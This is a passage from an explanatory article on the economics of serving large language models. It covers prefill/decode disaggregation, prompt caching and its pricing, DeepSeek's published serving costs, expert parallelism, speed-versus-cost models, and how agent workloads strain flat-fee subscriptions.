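The two phases can also run on different kinds of chip. Patel and colleagues proposed newer H100s for prefill and older A100s for decode, which needs less arithmetic. In simulated clusters, their designs delivered up to 1.4 times the throughput at 20% lower cost. In 2026, Chen and colleagues used a fleet simulator and instead assigned prefill to the cheaper GPU. The best pairing probably depends on rental prices and delay targets.

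### What production systems do in 2026

vLLM's current engine turns on chunked prefill by default wherever possible, according to Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*. They ran older versions of vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving system, on the same GPU with default settings. vLLM's median wait for the first token was up to 64 times as long as SGLang's, a kind of gap usually attributed to SGLang's cache in benchmarks. With those settings, only SGLang chunked long prefills on that GPU. Turning on chunking in vLLM removed 78% of the difference in capacity between the two systems at the load where that difference was largest.

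Separated prefill spread more slowly. Hao AI Lab (2025), the research group behind DistServe, recalls that few adopted it in 2024 because it required a major redesign of existing software. In 2025 nearly all the main open-source serving systems added support, as companies began to care more about delay and to run models on hundreds of GPUs. But Mitra, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Buzz*, report that large-scale use remains limited because the systems are hard to configure and coordinate. They compared hundreds of thousands of designs and found that separation helps most with larger models and traffic dominated by long prompts. Zhong and colleagues themselves suggest that chunking on shared GPUs may be better for work without a deadline, since it makes fuller use of the chips.

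Several large services separate the phases. Mooncake, described below, runs the Kimi chatbot this way, and Meta's engineers built a version of vLLM that separates the phases for the company's own products, according to PyTorch. The method can also help on a single machine. vLLM's *Next-Level Inference* (2026) reports that it raised goodput 2.5 times in a test by AMD and Embedded LLM with eight AMD accelerators.

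In a July 2026 deployment, a team at the software company DaoCloud served GLM-5.2, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, on 24 NVIDIA B300 GPUs, 16 for prefill and 8 for decode. The team aimed for an average of at most 2.5 seconds to the first token and 20 milliseconds per token after that. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) reports that the team gave up about 8% of its prefill throughput per GPU to make room for the caches of very long prompts. Tests lasting several days also exposed a slow memory leak that short benchmarks had missed.

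### Smaller numbers and guessed tokens

The GLM-5.2 service also used quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 would shrink the weights in the 70-billion-parameter example from 70 to 35 gigabytes. That nearly halves the data read per step for a single user, but saves only 22% for a batch of 64 with long conversations, because the caches stay the same size. Patil measured the effect of going from 16 bits to 8 on H100s and found that peak throughput rose 31% for a dense model and 69% to 74% for two mixture-of-experts models. On A100s, which have no built-in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, the dense model got slower. Rounding can also make answers worse, so providers have to test each quantized model. DaoCloud's 4-bit version scored in line with results other users had published for GLM-5.2.

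Speculative decoding produces several tokens in one decode step. A small, fast predictor guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in parallel, as it would in a short prefill. If it accepts the first two of three guesses and replaces the third with its own choice, the step has produced three tokens. The standard checking rule preserves answer quality because the large model determines every final token. The speedup comes from using idle arithmetic units, so it shrinks when batches are large and conversations are short. It also disappears when the guesses get worse. The service then slows down without reporting an error, which is why DaoCloud's team checks the acceptance rate first when decoding slows. The team's largest improvement came from fixing a problem that arose when speculative decoding was combined with separated prefill. Newly transferred requests had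 one token to process while the others had four, and the mismatch pushed the whole batch onto a slower software path. Padding the new requests with dummy guesses cut the average time per token from about 40 to 22 milliseconds.

### Reusing a prompt's cache

These methods make the work cheaper or less disruptive, but a server can sometimes skip much of it. Many requests begin with the same text as earlier ones, such as a company's instructions, a contract or the conversation so far. The KV cache for that shared opening, or prefix, is the same each time, so a server that has kept it can start prefill at the first new token.

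The match has to be exact from the first token, because the cache entries for each token depend on all the tokens before it. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works at Kimi, the chatbot of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The system divides each prompt into blocks of 512 tokens and computes a fingerprint for each block from its own tokens and everything before them. In a sample of live traffic, two requests of 6,955 and 6,472 tokens had the same first 12 fingerprints, so the second could reuse the cache entries for 6,144 tokens. A different date in the first line of the second request would have changed all its fingerprints and prevented any reuse. Developers therefore put fixed material at the start of a prompt and changing material at the end.

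GPU memory is too scarce to hold every prefix for long. Mooncake pools the ordinary memory and solid-state drives of its GPU servers, stores caches there and copies the most popular blocks to several machines. With the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, a 50,000-token prefix takes up 8.2 gigabytes. Sending it over an 800-gigabit-per-second network, the speed used in the Mooncake paper's tests, takes at least 0.08 seconds, while recomputing it on eight H100s takes more than half a second. When a server has discarded a prefix, the user waits longer for the first token and the provider pays for the same prefill again. The extra work also delays other requests if the machines are already busy.

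How often reuse succeeds depends on the traffic. Qin and colleagues published an hour's sample of 23,608 Kimi requests, with prompts averaging 8,590 tokens and answers averaging 182. A store of 1,000 blocks would have had a hit rate of 34%, and one of 50,000 blocks would have reached 55%. An even larger store did not help, because over half of the blocks were used only once, while a few were used tens of thousands of times. A Moonshot service for asking questions about research papers could reuse as much as 90%. Anwar and Keshvadi cite figures that put the share of prompt tokens appearing in more than one request at 85% to 97% in agent and long-context workloads. Researchers now also study which prefixes to keep; *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) criticizes earlier separated systems for caching everything until space runs out.

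To test the whole system, Qin and colleagues replayed real Kimi traffic on a stand-in model with the same architecture as Llama 2 70B. With ten machines for prefill and ten for decode, Mooncake handled about 75% more requests within its delay limits than 20 machines running vLLM. That figure combines the effects of separating prefill from decode and reusing earlier computation. It would probably be smaller against today's vLLM, which splits long prefills into chunks by default.

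Kimi's traffic was growing faster than Moonshot could add GPUs, so Mooncake also had to refuse some requests. Refusing a request after its prefill, because no decode machine had room, wasted that work. In a test that replayed the traffic at double speed on 16 machines, checking for decode room before starting the prefill cut refusals from 4,183 to 3,771. It also made the load swing back and forth, because the check used the decode machines' current load instead of their load when the prefill would end. Predicting the later load reduced refusals to 3,589.

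### What a cached prompt costs

Providers sell this reuse to developers as prompt caching. They usually charge more than the ordinary input price to store a prefix (a cache write) and much less each time it is reused (a cache read). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model of that name, released in September 2026, at $10 per million input tokens, $12.50 per million for cache writes and $1 per million for cache reads.

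Suppose a law firm asks 20 questions about a 50,000-token contract. The table excludes the cost of the questions and answers, which is the same either way.

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without caching: 20 × 50,000 | 1,000,000 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| With caching: one write | 50,000 | $12.50 | $0.63 |
| With caching: 19 reads | 950,000 | $1.00 | $0.95 |
| With caching: total | 1,000,000 | | $1.58 |

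Caching cuts this part of the bill by 84%. It saves money from the second question on, because writing to the cache costs 25% more than ordinary input and reading from it costs 90% less. For each question, the firm pays 5 cents for the contract if the prefix is still in the cache and 63 cents if it has to be written again. If the questions came so far apart that the cache had always expired, the firm would pay $12.50, more than without caching.

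According to Anthropic, customers can store a prefix for five minutes at 1.25 times the input price or for an hour at twice the input price. The higher price for an hour makes sense because a stored prefix takes up space that other customers' caches could use. Anthropic's October 2025 price list set cache reads at 10% of the input price, but the share is much lower on its newest models. For *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and 20 cents per million for cache reads, or 2.5%. With a five-minute write at the usual 1.25 times the input price, the 20 questions would cost $0.69 with caching and $8 without.

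### A price list sorted by urgency

By late 2026 these mechanisms had turned the single price per token of 2022 into a list of prices for different kinds of work. The separate prices for input and output reflect the different costs of prefill and decode. The price of output is five times that of input for GPT-6 Astra, its smaller relatives Sol and Luna, and Claude Fable 5.2. In the earlier 70-billion-parameter example, the cost ratio was about nine at a batch size of 64, and it changed with the batch size and the length of the conversation. Since such different models all have the same price ratio, it seems to be set by convention rather than calculated from each model's costs.

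| Model | Input | Cache read | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |

Prices are in dollars per million tokens at standard speed. Long prompts can cost more, in line with the memory they occupy. If a prompt to GPT-6 Astra exceeds 272,000 tokens, OpenAI doubles the input and cache prices and multiplies the output price by 1.5 for the whole request.

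Separate input and output prices tie the buyer's bill to use and protect the provider from customers who ask for unusually long answers. A lower price for cached input encourages customers to arrange their prompts so that servers can reuse them. This reuse frees GPUs for other requests, and the buyer pays less and usually gets the first token sooner.

Other prices depend on how long the customer can wait. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra lists the rates, and its general price page describes each service.

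| Service | GPT-6 Astra, input and output | What the buyer gets | What the provider gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $10 and $50 | An answer right away, at ordinary priority | The full price |
| Batch | $5 and $25 | Results over the next 24 hours | Work it can move to quiet hours |
| Flex | $5 and $25 | Slower answers, and at times none for lack of capacity | Work it can delay or turn away |
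| Fast, formerly Priority | $20 and $100 | High speed and reliability, without a contract | Payment for keeping capacity ready |
| Scale Tier and Reserved Capacity | By negotiation | Capacity for large workloads | Demand it can plan for |

Batch processing is cheap because it fills hours when machines would otherwise stand idle. At 50% utilization, decode on the example server costs $1.62 per million tokens, and filling half of the idle time with delayed work lowers the average to $1.08. Without a delay target, the server can also run larger batches, which lowers the cost further. The provider can thus sell these tokens at half price and still be better off, as long as customers don't use the cheaper service for work they would otherwise have bought at full price. DeepSeek's off-peak discounts apply the same idea by varying prices with the time of day. Buyers can also combine discounts. OpenAI's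 batch rates halve the cache prices too, so the 20 questions about the contract would cost 79 cents if the prefix were still in the cache for each one.

Flex gives the provider even more freedom, since the provider can reject requests when its machines are full. It suits experiments and background jobs, and OpenAI recommends it for low-priority work. Fast mode, which OpenAI called priority processing until July 2026, is for urgent requests. Customers who don't need quick answers no longer have to share the cost of the smaller batches and spare capacity that quick answers require. Sorting requests by urgency also lets the provider know which ones can wait during a shortage.

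Reserved throughput removes the most uncertainty. A customer agrees in advance to pay for a set amount of capacity, so the provider knows how much to set aside and receives the income even if the customer uses less. In return, the customer no longer depends on spare capacity at busy times. But the customer takes on the risk of idle machines, and when usage is low, the price per token can be well above the standard rate. OpenAI publishes no prices for its reserved services and refers buyers to its sales team.

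### Cheaper tokens and the cost of a task

The price of a given level of ability has fallen a great deal. Davinci cost $20 per million tokens in September 2022. In late 2026, GPT-6 Luna cost 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens, which is 40 to 200 times less. Over about four years, that is a fall by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 4 each year. The price of equal ability fell even faster, because Luna is much more capable than Davinci.

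The price of near-best performance can fall within months. *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (eesel, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 at half the price of Claude Fable 5, charging $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and described it as coming close to Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* rates it above Fable 5 at many tasks. Anthropic later cut the price of its top model too, from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1 to $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2.

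Prices for the newest and best models have not fallen as steadily. GPT-6 Astra costs half as much per input token as Davinci did in 2022, but 2.5 times as much per output token. By CloudZero's comparison, it also costs 2.5 times the promotional rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Customers who always want the strongest model therefore benefit much less from falling prices than those with a fixed task that an older or smaller model can handle.

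A lower price per token does not always make a task cheaper, because models divide text into tokens differently. Since Claude Opus 4.7, the same text has produced roughly 30% more tokens than in older Claude models, according to eesel's *Claude Fable 5.1 pricing*. Opus prices per token have stayed the same since Opus 4.5, so a customer who moved from Opus 4.5 to 4.7 paid about 30% more to send the same document. Even with a 20% price cut, the customer would have paid about 4% more.

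Reasoning has a larger effect, because customers also pay the output price for hidden reasoning tokens. Suppose GPT-6 Astra solves a problem with 2,000 output tokens, which cost 10 cents. If GPT-6 Sol needs 15,000 tokens for the same problem, they cost 15 cents, even though each token costs a fifth as much. Agents multiply the token count again because they work in many steps. Failed attempts also add to the cost. If a model costs 6 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs 12 cents on average, plus the cost of detecting failures.

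## 2025: why large, steady traffic makes tokens cheaper

Mixture-of-experts models need far more simultaneous users to share the cost of reading their weights than the dense 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, because a component called the router picks only a few experts to process each token.

The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a design of this kind. Each model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them per token. The router picks 8 of the 256 experts in a layer for each token, and another expert processes every token. A token therefore needs about half as much arithmetic as in the dense example, but the provider must keep nearly ten times as many weights in memory.

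Small batches use those weights poorly. If the router picks experts evenly and independently, as Erdil assumes, then on average:

share of experts read per step = 1 − (1 − 8/256)^batch size

The server reads 3% of the experts to process one request and 87% to process a batch of 64. In that batch, each expert processes only two tokens on average, whereas every weight in a dense model would be used for all 64. On an H100 with 8-bit weights, a dense model needs a batch of about 295 before arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. When each expert processes only one token in 32, the batch has to be about 9,400. Yuan and Long (2026) call this 32-fold increase the "MoE tax" in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*.

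No eight-GPU server has enough memory for that many long conversations. Eight H100s, with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, cannot hold even the model's weights at 8 bits. Large services therefore spread the experts over many servers, a method called expert parallelism.

### How expert parallelism works

Each GPU keeps its own copy of the attention weights and handles its own share of the conversations, including their KV caches. The operator divides the experts among the GPUs. In each layer, a decode step then runs as follows:

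1. Each GPU runs attention for its own conversations, and the router picks eight experts for each new token.
2. The GPU sends the token's data to the GPUs that hold those experts.
3. Each expert processes all the tokens that have arrived from the whole group as one batch.
4. The results return to the GPU that sent the token, which adds them up and starts on the next layer.

DeepSeek's *Day 6*, an early 2025 account of its serving system, describes decode groups of 18 servers with 144 GPUs. Each GPU holds two experts per layer, plus a copy of the one that processes every token. If each GPU handles 64 conversations, the group produces 9,216 tokens per step. Each token goes to eight experts, so each of the 288 expert slots receives 256 tokens on average. On a single eight-GPU server with the same load per GPU, each expert would receive an average of 16. Each GPU in the large group also reads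 only two experts per layer instead of 32, which shortens the step.

This arrangement slows communication between GPUs. Each token's data goes to at most eight GPUs however large the group is, so Erdil finds that spreading the experts more widely adds little to the volume of data. But more of it has to travel between servers, where an H100 system gives each GPU 50 gigabytes per second instead of the 450 available inside a server. DeepSeek hides much of the delay by splitting each batch in two, so the GPUs can compute one half while the other half waits for data to cross the network.

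Uneven loads are another problem, because one overloaded GPU makes all the others wait. The 288 places hold 256 experts and 32 extra copies, which share the work of popular experts. DeepSeek also balances the number of requests and the amount of cache on each GPU.

Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) likewise concludes that output per server rises as the experts are spread over more servers. But an operator using DeepSeek's layout has to add decode capacity in groups of 18 servers, and a fault in one GPU can interrupt answers across its group.

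### A day of DeepSeek's traffic

DeepSeek published figures for its whole V3 and R1 service over 24 hours, from noon on 27 February 2025, Beijing time. The service ran on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It occupied 278 servers with eight GPUs each at the peak and 226.75 on average. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

226.75 servers × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

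For revenue, it imagined charging every token at R1's prices.

| | Tokens | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and the $73 difference comes from rounding the token counts. Subtracting the rent leaves $474,955, which is 545% of the rent. DeepSeek called this percentage a "cost profit margin". Company accounts usually express profit as a share of revenue, which here is 84.5%.

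The throughput figures let us estimate the costs of prefill and decode separately. A server processed about 73,700 input tokens per second in prefill, including cached ones, or wrote about 14,800 output tokens per second in decode. At those rates, the day's traffic would have occupied about 95 servers for prefill and 131 for decode. The total almost exactly matches the reported average, which suggests the figures are consistent. At $16 per server-hour, decode cost about 30 cents per million output tokens and prefill about 6 cents per million input tokens.

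Reaching that level took a lot of traffic. Users received 20 to 22 tokens per second, so each decode server must have been working on roughly 700 answers at once, and a group of 18 servers on about 12,700. If answers averaged 500 tokens, keeping one group that full would take some 530 new requests every second. Compressing their caches helps these models handle so many answers at once. By Erdil's estimate, they store about 60 kilobytes per token, compared with 164 for the dense example, but need more arithmetic in attention.

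DeepSeek itself pointed out that the 545% was not its actual profit. V3 cost customers much less than R1, the website and app were free, and night-time users of the paid interface got discounts. The calculation also counts only GPU rent, leaving out research, training runs and salaries. It covers a single day, and the $2 rent is an assumption. Even so, DeepSeek would have covered the rent if it had collected only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue.

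The rent is also lower because DeepSeek moved some servers to research and training at night, after using all the available ones to answer requests during the day. The calculation charges the service only for the hours it used. If DeepSeek had kept 278 servers on the service around the clock, the cost would have been $106,752, or 23% more, and the ratio would have fallen to about 426%. Many hosting companies cannot shift servers to training in this way because they only host models, so they have to find other buyers for the idle hours.

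### Cheaper at night

Providers can also use prices to shift some of the load to off-peak hours. From 26 February 2025, DeepSeek cut V3's price by half and R1's by three quarters between 12:30 and 8:30 a.m. Beijing time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek slashes off-peak prices to balance out AI demand* (2025). The company had just resumed selling credit to customers after a surge in demand. At the discounted price, a million R1 output tokens cost about 55 cents, still well above the 30 cents of rent needed to decode them. DeepSeek ended the discounts on 5 September 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025).

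Time-based prices returned in 2026, this time as an increase. Jiang (2026) reported in *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* that DeepSeek made a 75% price cut on its V4 models permanent in May, setting off a price war, but was planning a surcharge for busy hours by the end of June. The final rates took effect on 16 August. The price of a million output tokens rose from 87 cents to $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 at other times for V4 Pro, and from 28 cents to $1.32 and 66 cents for the smaller V4 Flash.

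DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists peak hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time on weekdays, or 35 of the week's 168 hours. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). Moving work out of office hours can explain the gap between peak and off-peak rates. But even the off-peak rates were more than double the old prices, so DeepSeek was probably also trying to raise revenue or reduce total demand.

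From 14 September DeepSeek sent requests for V4 Pro to the new V4.1 Flash, which it described as better, faster and cheaper, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026). V4.1 Flash output cost 4 yuan per million tokens off-peak and 8 yuan at peak. Serving both models' customers with one model also makes it easier to fill large batches.

### Erdil's model of speed and cost

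DeepSeek's 30 cents bought fairly slow output. In June 2025 Erdil published a model of how much more a provider must spend to give each user a faster stream. Its inputs are the design of the AI model, the number of bits per weight, the length of the conversations and the properties and rent of the GPU. For a given number of GPUs and a given batch size, it works out the least step time as in the earlier example and adds delays for communication and start-up. The cost follows from that time:

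cost per token = number of GPUs × rent per second × time per token ÷ batch size

The weights and caches have to fit in the GPUs' combined memory. To allow for real conditions, Erdil assumes that an H100 reaches at most 70% of its rated compute and 75% of its rated bandwidth. He then compares many combinations of GPU count, batch size and ways of dividing the work, and keeps those for which no alternative is both faster and cheaper. These combinations form a curve that shows the lowest cost at each speed.

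An early, simplified version of Erdil's model shows why adding GPUs eventually stops making token generation faster. Splitting the weights across more GPUs reduces the time needed to read them, but increases the time the GPUs take to exchange results. The table applies the simplified formula to Llama 3 70B, assuming 16-bit weights, short conversations, a batch of 64 and H100s at $2 an hour.

| GPUs | Exchanging results | Reading weights | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
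|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 | $0.45 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 | $0.96 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 162 | $5.37 |

Going from 8 to 26 GPUs makes each user's stream about 50% faster and doubles the cost. Beyond 26 GPUs the stream slows down, so spending more can't make it any faster with this hardware and method. For the same reason, doubling memory bandwidth alone cuts the time per token by only about 20% or less in short conversations.

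The full model adds expert parallelism, speculative decoding and limits on network bandwidth. To choose one point on each curve, Erdil assumes that customers value a token in proportion to its speed raised to some power. A power of about 3 best fitted public data on providers' speeds and prices, which would make a token that arrives twice as fast worth eight times as much. The results below use a power of 4 and models with 8-bit weights.

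| Model | GPUs | Batch size | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8 | 58 | 61 | $1.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7 | 136 | 107 | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 | 247 | 116 | $1.10 |

At the same rent per GPU-hour, DeepSeek's own service delivered about a fifth of the speed in the table's last row for just over a quarter of the cost. Erdil estimates that the highest possible speed for DeepSeek-V3 is 215 tokens per second, on 14 GPUs that serve one user at a time. By the cost formula, that setup would cost about $36 per million tokens, which is 33 times the cost in the last row for less than twice the speed.

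Long conversations make tokens more expensive at every point on the curve. With a context of 100,000 tokens, Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, has to read 36 gigabytes of cache for every token of output. The reading alone costs $6.06 per million tokens, and larger batches do not reduce that cost.

The main results assume that demand always fills the batch, so they leave out idle time. They also assume that all conversations in a batch have the same length, that the router uses experts evenly, and that communication never overlaps with computing. DeepSeek's system does overlap them, so the model may be too pessimistic about that system. Erdil checked the model against hosting companies' advertised speeds and prices, not their costs. The general shape of the curve is therefore more reliable than any dollar figure.

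### Selling a point on the curve

Benchmarks show the same steep rise. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* ("DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar") gives costs for R1 on NVIDIA's B200, a newer GPU, priced at $1.95 per GPU-hour. A million tokens cost $0.66 at 78 tokens per second for each user, $2.16 at 143, and $5.80 at 207. By these figures, a GPU could serve about ten users at the lowest speed, but at the highest, each user would need more than two GPUs.

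A provider can offer a premium fast mode by operating further up this curve. It can send urgent requests to machines with smaller batches, or to groups with more GPUs per copy of the model, and charge more to make up for serving fewer users at once. OpenAI charges twice the standard price for GPT-6 Astra in its Fast mode. On the lower part of the B200 curve, doubling the cost raises speed by about 40%. This is only a guide to what such a surcharge could pay for, because OpenAI uses a different model and part of its price is for priority at busy times.

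DeepSeek made the opposite choice. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief* argues that the company deliberately put many users on each GPU and accepted slow output because it had little interest in earning money from its chat app or interface. Other companies hosting the same open models could offer faster service or longer contexts.

Every extra speed tier also divides the traffic. A provider with 12,000 simultaneous users can fill one DeepSeek-style decode group. If a tenth of them pay for speed, the provider needs a separate set of machines for those 1,200 users, and those machines will be harder to keep busy. Providers with more customers can offer more tiers without leaving machines half empty.

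### How much scale is enough

Yuan and Long estimate that serving R1 cheaply takes a cluster of 96 to 320 GPUs, costing $4 million to $13 million, and thousands of simultaneous users at all times. In calculating costs, they spread the purchase price over two years and add electricity.

| Hardware | Load | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s, $350,000 | 16 users at 17 tokens per second | $21 |
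| The same server | 100 users at 6 tokens per second | $9.41 |
| 12 such servers with expert parallelism | 2,787 tokens per second from each GPU | $0.26 |

The last row uses results from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), which reproduced DeepSeek's approach in open software on 96 H100s. Yuan and Long count all 96 GPUs as generating output, although the system also needs GPUs for prefill. If prefill used the same share of the machines as at DeepSeek, the cost would rise from 26 cents to about 45 cents.

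The 80-fold gap between the first row and the last probably overstates the effect of scale. Yuan and Long took the single-server speeds from one GitHub user's benchmark, in which the software seems to have performed poorly. The 4-bit weights occupy about 400 gigabytes, and eight H100s can read them in 15 milliseconds, so a hundred users could in principle get 67 tokens per second each, 11 times what the benchmark recorded. If good software reached a quarter of that speed, a million tokens would cost about $3.50. The cluster would still be about 13 times cheaper, and part of that advantage comes from having more users per GPU.

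This gap gives providers with heavy traffic an advantage over small ones. The very largest providers gain less over the merely large, because the savings level off once each expert has enough tokens to keep the arithmetic units busy. DeepSeek's average load was only about seven decode groups. A mid-sized cloud company can afford a group or two, and it can use LMSYS's open code. Competition from such companies seems to have kept prices near costs for some open models. Erdil compared 2024 prices for two Llama 3 models with the estimated GPU rent and found that the prices were less than twice the rent. Outside hosts cannot compete in the same way on a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

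### Special chips, small models and self-hosting

Yuan and Long argue that customers without large, steady traffic need a different chip. A GPU has far more computing power than decode can use at low traffic, and its high-bandwidth memory is scarce and expensive. They favour the HTX-301, a chip from the Taiwanese company Skymizer that uses an older manufacturing process and ordinary computer memory. By their figures, a $28,000 server can run R1 for two users at 20.3 tokens per second each, for about $12 per million tokens, and a single $19,000 card can serve one user at about 16 tokens per second, for $20 per million.

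The paper reads partly as a case for the product. Skymizer's chief executive and a product director provided information on prices and capabilities, and the paper uses rated speeds for the chip but a measured benchmark for the GPU server. Even by the paper's own figures, $12 per million tokens is 46 times the cost on the large cluster. The $12 figure also assumes that both users generate text day and night for two years. At 10% utilization, the cost would be well over $100 per million tokens. The low purchase price is a stronger argument for the product, because a buyer who needs R1 on site for a few people would otherwise have to spend about $350,000.

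Other specialized chips are built for speed. Groq's chip keeps all its data in very fast on-chip memory, and Erdil found that it generated tokens two to three times as fast as the quickest service on NVIDIA hardware. But each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so Yuan and Long calculate that running R1 would take about 1,700 chips. Such hardware suits a fast mode with many paying users better than a small office.

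Many customers can avoid most of the problem by using a smaller model. Llama 3.1 8B fits on one GPU and, because it is dense, needs far fewer users to keep that GPU busy than a mixture-of-experts model would. In Patil's measurements, it cost 79 cents per million output tokens at ten requests per second, with the GPU at $6.98 an hour. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74, that would be about 31 cents. OpenAI charges 50 cents per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, plus 10 cents per million input tokens, so a company with steady traffic at that level could save money by running the small model itself. At one request per second, the small model would cost nearly $3 per million output tokens, and Luna would be much cheaper. Luna is also likely to be more capable, and the comparison leaves out the wages of the staff who run the server.

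With a large model, self-hosting rarely wins on price. The test is how many tokens the machine must produce to match a hosted service:

break-even output per hour = hourly machine cost ÷ hosted price per token

With DeepSeek's mix of traffic, R1's early 2025 prices came to $3.35 per million output tokens, including the charges for input. Yuan and Long's eight-GPU server costs $21 an hour, so it would have to generate 6.3 million output tokens an hour, or about 1,740 per second, to break even at those prices. In the benchmark, it reached 620. A well-tuned server running at a quarter of the ideal speed would reach about 1,700, so it would come close to breaking even only if it were full at all hours.

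Some customers will pay the difference. Yuan and Long point to government-backed clouds, telecoms companies with equipment at remote sites, and businesses that want their models on their own premises. An organization that cannot send its data to an outside provider has to either run the large model on machines it can own or use a smaller one, however cheap hosted tokens are.

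## 2025 and 2026: agents strain flat-fee subscriptions

Most people who pay for a hosted model pay a flat monthly fee, not a price per token. In 2023 ChatGPT's $20 fee probably covered the cost of computing for most subscribers, because a person can type only so many questions in a day. Agents removed that limit, because they keep working without waiting for the user. Rolfes (2026) describes an agent's working loop in *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price*, an analyst note for the data company PitchBook. The agent plans, calls a tool such as a file search or a test program, reads the result and plans again. It does this dozens of times per task, and rereads a growing context on each pass.

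### How one task reads 1.6 million tokens

The rereading happens because the model needs the whole history at every step, and the agent's software usually sends it again with each call. Suppose a coding task takes 40 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of file contents, test results and the model's own replies. Step 1 reads 2,000 tokens, step 2 reads 4,000 and step 40 reads 80,000. The total is:

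input tokens read = tokens added per step × steps × (steps + 1) ÷ 2

That gives 2,000 × 40 × 41 ÷ 2 = 1,640,000 tokens, compared with 80,000 if the model read each token only once. The total grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the model reads 6.48 million tokens in an 80-step task, almost four times as many.

Prompt caching suits this pattern well, because each call begins with exactly the text of the call before. At the list prices given earlier, the input for the 40-step task costs:

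| | Tokens | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without caching | 1,640,000 | $16.40 | $13.12 |
| With caching: writes | 80,000 | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| With caching: reads | 1,560,000 | $1.56 | $0.31 |
| With caching: total | 1,640,000 | $2.56 | $1.11 |

Caching cuts the input bill by 84% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for Claude Fable 5.2. But if the user takes a break before step 30 and the cache expires, the server has to process 58,000 old tokens again, which adds 67 cents to the Astra bill.

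With caching, output can cost more than input. If the model writes 500 visible tokens per step, the 40 steps add $1.00 at Astra's prices. If it also writes 1,500 hidden reasoning tokens per step, discarded afterwards, those add $3.00, more than all the input costs. The task then costs $6.56. At list prices, a $20 subscription fee, enough for about a thousand chats in 2023, would cover three such tasks.

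Caching doesn't remove the load on the machines either. The eight-H100 server from the earlier examples has room for about 420 conversations of 8,192 tokens, but only about 43 agents with 80,000 tokens each. Agents also leave few gaps between calls, since each call follows as soon as the tool has finished, at any hour. Some software limits the growth of the history by compacting it, or replacing it with a shorter summary.

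Many coding tools let one agent start several others, called subagents. In principle, this can reduce rereading. Four subagents that each start with an empty context and take ten steps would read 440,000 tokens in all, compared with 1.64 million for one agent taking forty steps. But each subagent needs its own copy of the instructions and often of the same files, and all four occupy the provider's machines at once. In the OpenAI forum thread *Has the 5-hour usage session been removed from Codex CLI?*, a reply to a user who kept running out of usage named large contexts, many tool calls and multiple subagents as likely causes.

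Failed attempts further multiply the cost of a task, and by more than the success rate alone would suggest, because, as Rolfes points out, a model that misreads a task tends to misread it the next time too.

### Why the average subscriber misleads

Under a flat fee, light users subsidize heavy ones, as in a gym membership. Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $200 a month. The numbers below are invented, but the heavy users' cost is in line with an estimate discussed later.

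| Subscribers | Cost to serve each | At first | After two light users become heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $40 | 90 people, $3,600 | 88 people, $3,520 |
| Regular | $500 | 8 people, $4,000 | 8 people, $4,000 |
| Heavy | $3,500 | 2 people, $7,000 | 4 people, $14,000 |
| Total cost | | $14,600 | $21,520 |
| Fees | | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Left over | | $5,400 | −$1,520 |

At first, subscribers cost an average of $146 each to serve, though nine out of ten cost only $40 and two people account for almost half of the total. When two more people leave an agent running all day, the plan starts to lose money, even though the typical subscriber still costs $40.

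Raising the price works poorly because light users, who get the least for their money, have the most reason to leave. A fee of about $216 would cover the new cost if everyone stayed, but if 20 light users left, the average cost of serving the remaining 80 would rise to $259. Halving the maximum usage per person works better, because it lowers the total cost to $14,520 and affects only four of the 100 users. This is why providers have mostly responded to agents with caps, and why they can truthfully say that a new cap affects very few customers.

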